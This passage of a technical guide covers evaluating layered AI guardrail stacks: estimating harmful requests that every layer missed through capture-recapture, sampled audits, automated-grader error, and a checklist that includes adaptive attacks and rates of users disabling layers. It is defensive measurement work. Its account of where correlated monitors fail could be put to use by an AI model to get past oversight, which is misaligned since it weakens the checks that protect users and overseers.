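### Estimating misses in live traffic

After release, nobody knows which requests were harmful. It is tempting to estimate what the stack missed from the overlap between its layers, using a method called capture-recapture, which ecologists developed to count animals. Health researchers also use it to estimate how many deaths are missing from official records. If two sources both record a cases, and b and c cases appear in only one of them, the estimated number missing from both is:

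missed by both = b × c / a

*Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* applies this formula to official and church records, and states the assumption that the two are independent.

Suppose 100 harmful requests arrive, and two layers catch 90 each, 85 of them in common. Each layer catches 5 that the other misses, so together they catch 95 and miss 5. The formula gives 5 × 5 / 85, or about 0.3.

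The error comes from assuming that the second layer, which caught 94% of what the first layer caught (85 requests), also caught 94% of the 10 requests the first layer missed. It caught only 5 of those 10. The φ between the layers' misses is about 0.44, close to the median for Yang's pairs of LLM judges, so the example is realistic. The developer can't see the problem in live data, because no record shows the 5 requests that both layers missed. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a review of workplace deaths in Norway, also notes that researchers can't directly test whether two sources are independent.

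Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured how badly the method can fail. The experiment replayed recorded sessions of AI agents while interrupting the software that delivered two of the logs, so that both lost records in the same interruptions. An independent record gave the true number of actions. Across 277 runs of 316 to 353 actions, the estimate from those two logs was on average 54 actions too low. Its 95% interval was typically less than four actions wide but contained the true number in only 10 runs, so a narrow interval does not show that the estimate is right.

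Adding a record of a different kind largely solved the problem. When Theodoro combined the logs with a record of what the agents had changed by the end of each run, the interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs, or 269 of 300 if the 23 runs Theodoro excluded, mostly for timing faults, are counted as failures. But a third source doesn't always help. In simulations with three logs, losing a fifth more of the actions that one log couldn't record cut the share of correct intervals from about 95% to 19%. The equivalent problem for guardrails would be a kind of attack that is hard for every layer to detect.

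A developer can use the overlap between two positively correlated layers to estimate a rough lower limit on misses. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, so that researchers can check for dependence between them. For a guardrail stack, user reports or investigations of actual harm would be more useful as a third source than another LLM judge.

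### Auditing what got through

A more direct method is to check a random sample of what the stack let through, but misses are rare. If 100 requests in a million are harmful and the stack misses 5, a sample of 10,000 requests has only about a 5% chance of containing a miss. Finding none would put the upper bound at 300 misses per million, which is more than the 100 harmful requests.

The developer can check a larger share of suspicious requests, but must record each request's chance of selection. For example, if they check 1 in 10 of the highest-scoring requests and 1 in 1,000 of the rest, each miss they find represents 10 misses in the first group and 1,000 in the second. The low-scoring group still needs checking because a harmful request that every layer missed may well have a low score.

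An automated grader can't do this work alone, because a person would have to check what it flags. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when 0.1% of items break a rule, a grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of the others produces about as many false detections as real ones. Misses are much rarer than 0.1% in the example, so the same grader would flag about 1,000 harmless requests for every 5 real misses. The grader's error rates may also change when the developer changes the model. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a grader's error rates on one agent don't generally carry over to another.

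The developer can also add test items with known answers to live use, as in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous-looking commands, to check whether reviewers still stop what they should. The developer should rerun the original test set whenever a model version, a threshold or the order of the layers changes.

### What a stack evaluation should report

- **Definition of a stop:** which verdicts count, with results for both ways of counting reviews.
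- **Separate results:** miss and false alarm rates for each layer and for the unprotected model, on the same items.
- **Joint errors:** the number of joint misses and joint false alarms, the number of items tested and the 95% upper bounds.
- **Assembled results:** the stack's miss and false alarm rates, beside those of its best single layer.
- **Adaptive attacks:** the methods, the number of tries allowed and the success rate of each.
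- **Configuration:** the model version behind every verdict, and the prompts, thresholds and order of layers.
- **Grader error:** its disagreement with human labels, and how many items it refused to judge.
- **Override rate:** the share of warnings that people dismissed, given separately for warnings that needed action and those that didn't.
- **Disabling rate:** the share of users and of sessions with a layer turned off or loosened, and how many of those sessions ran in isolation.
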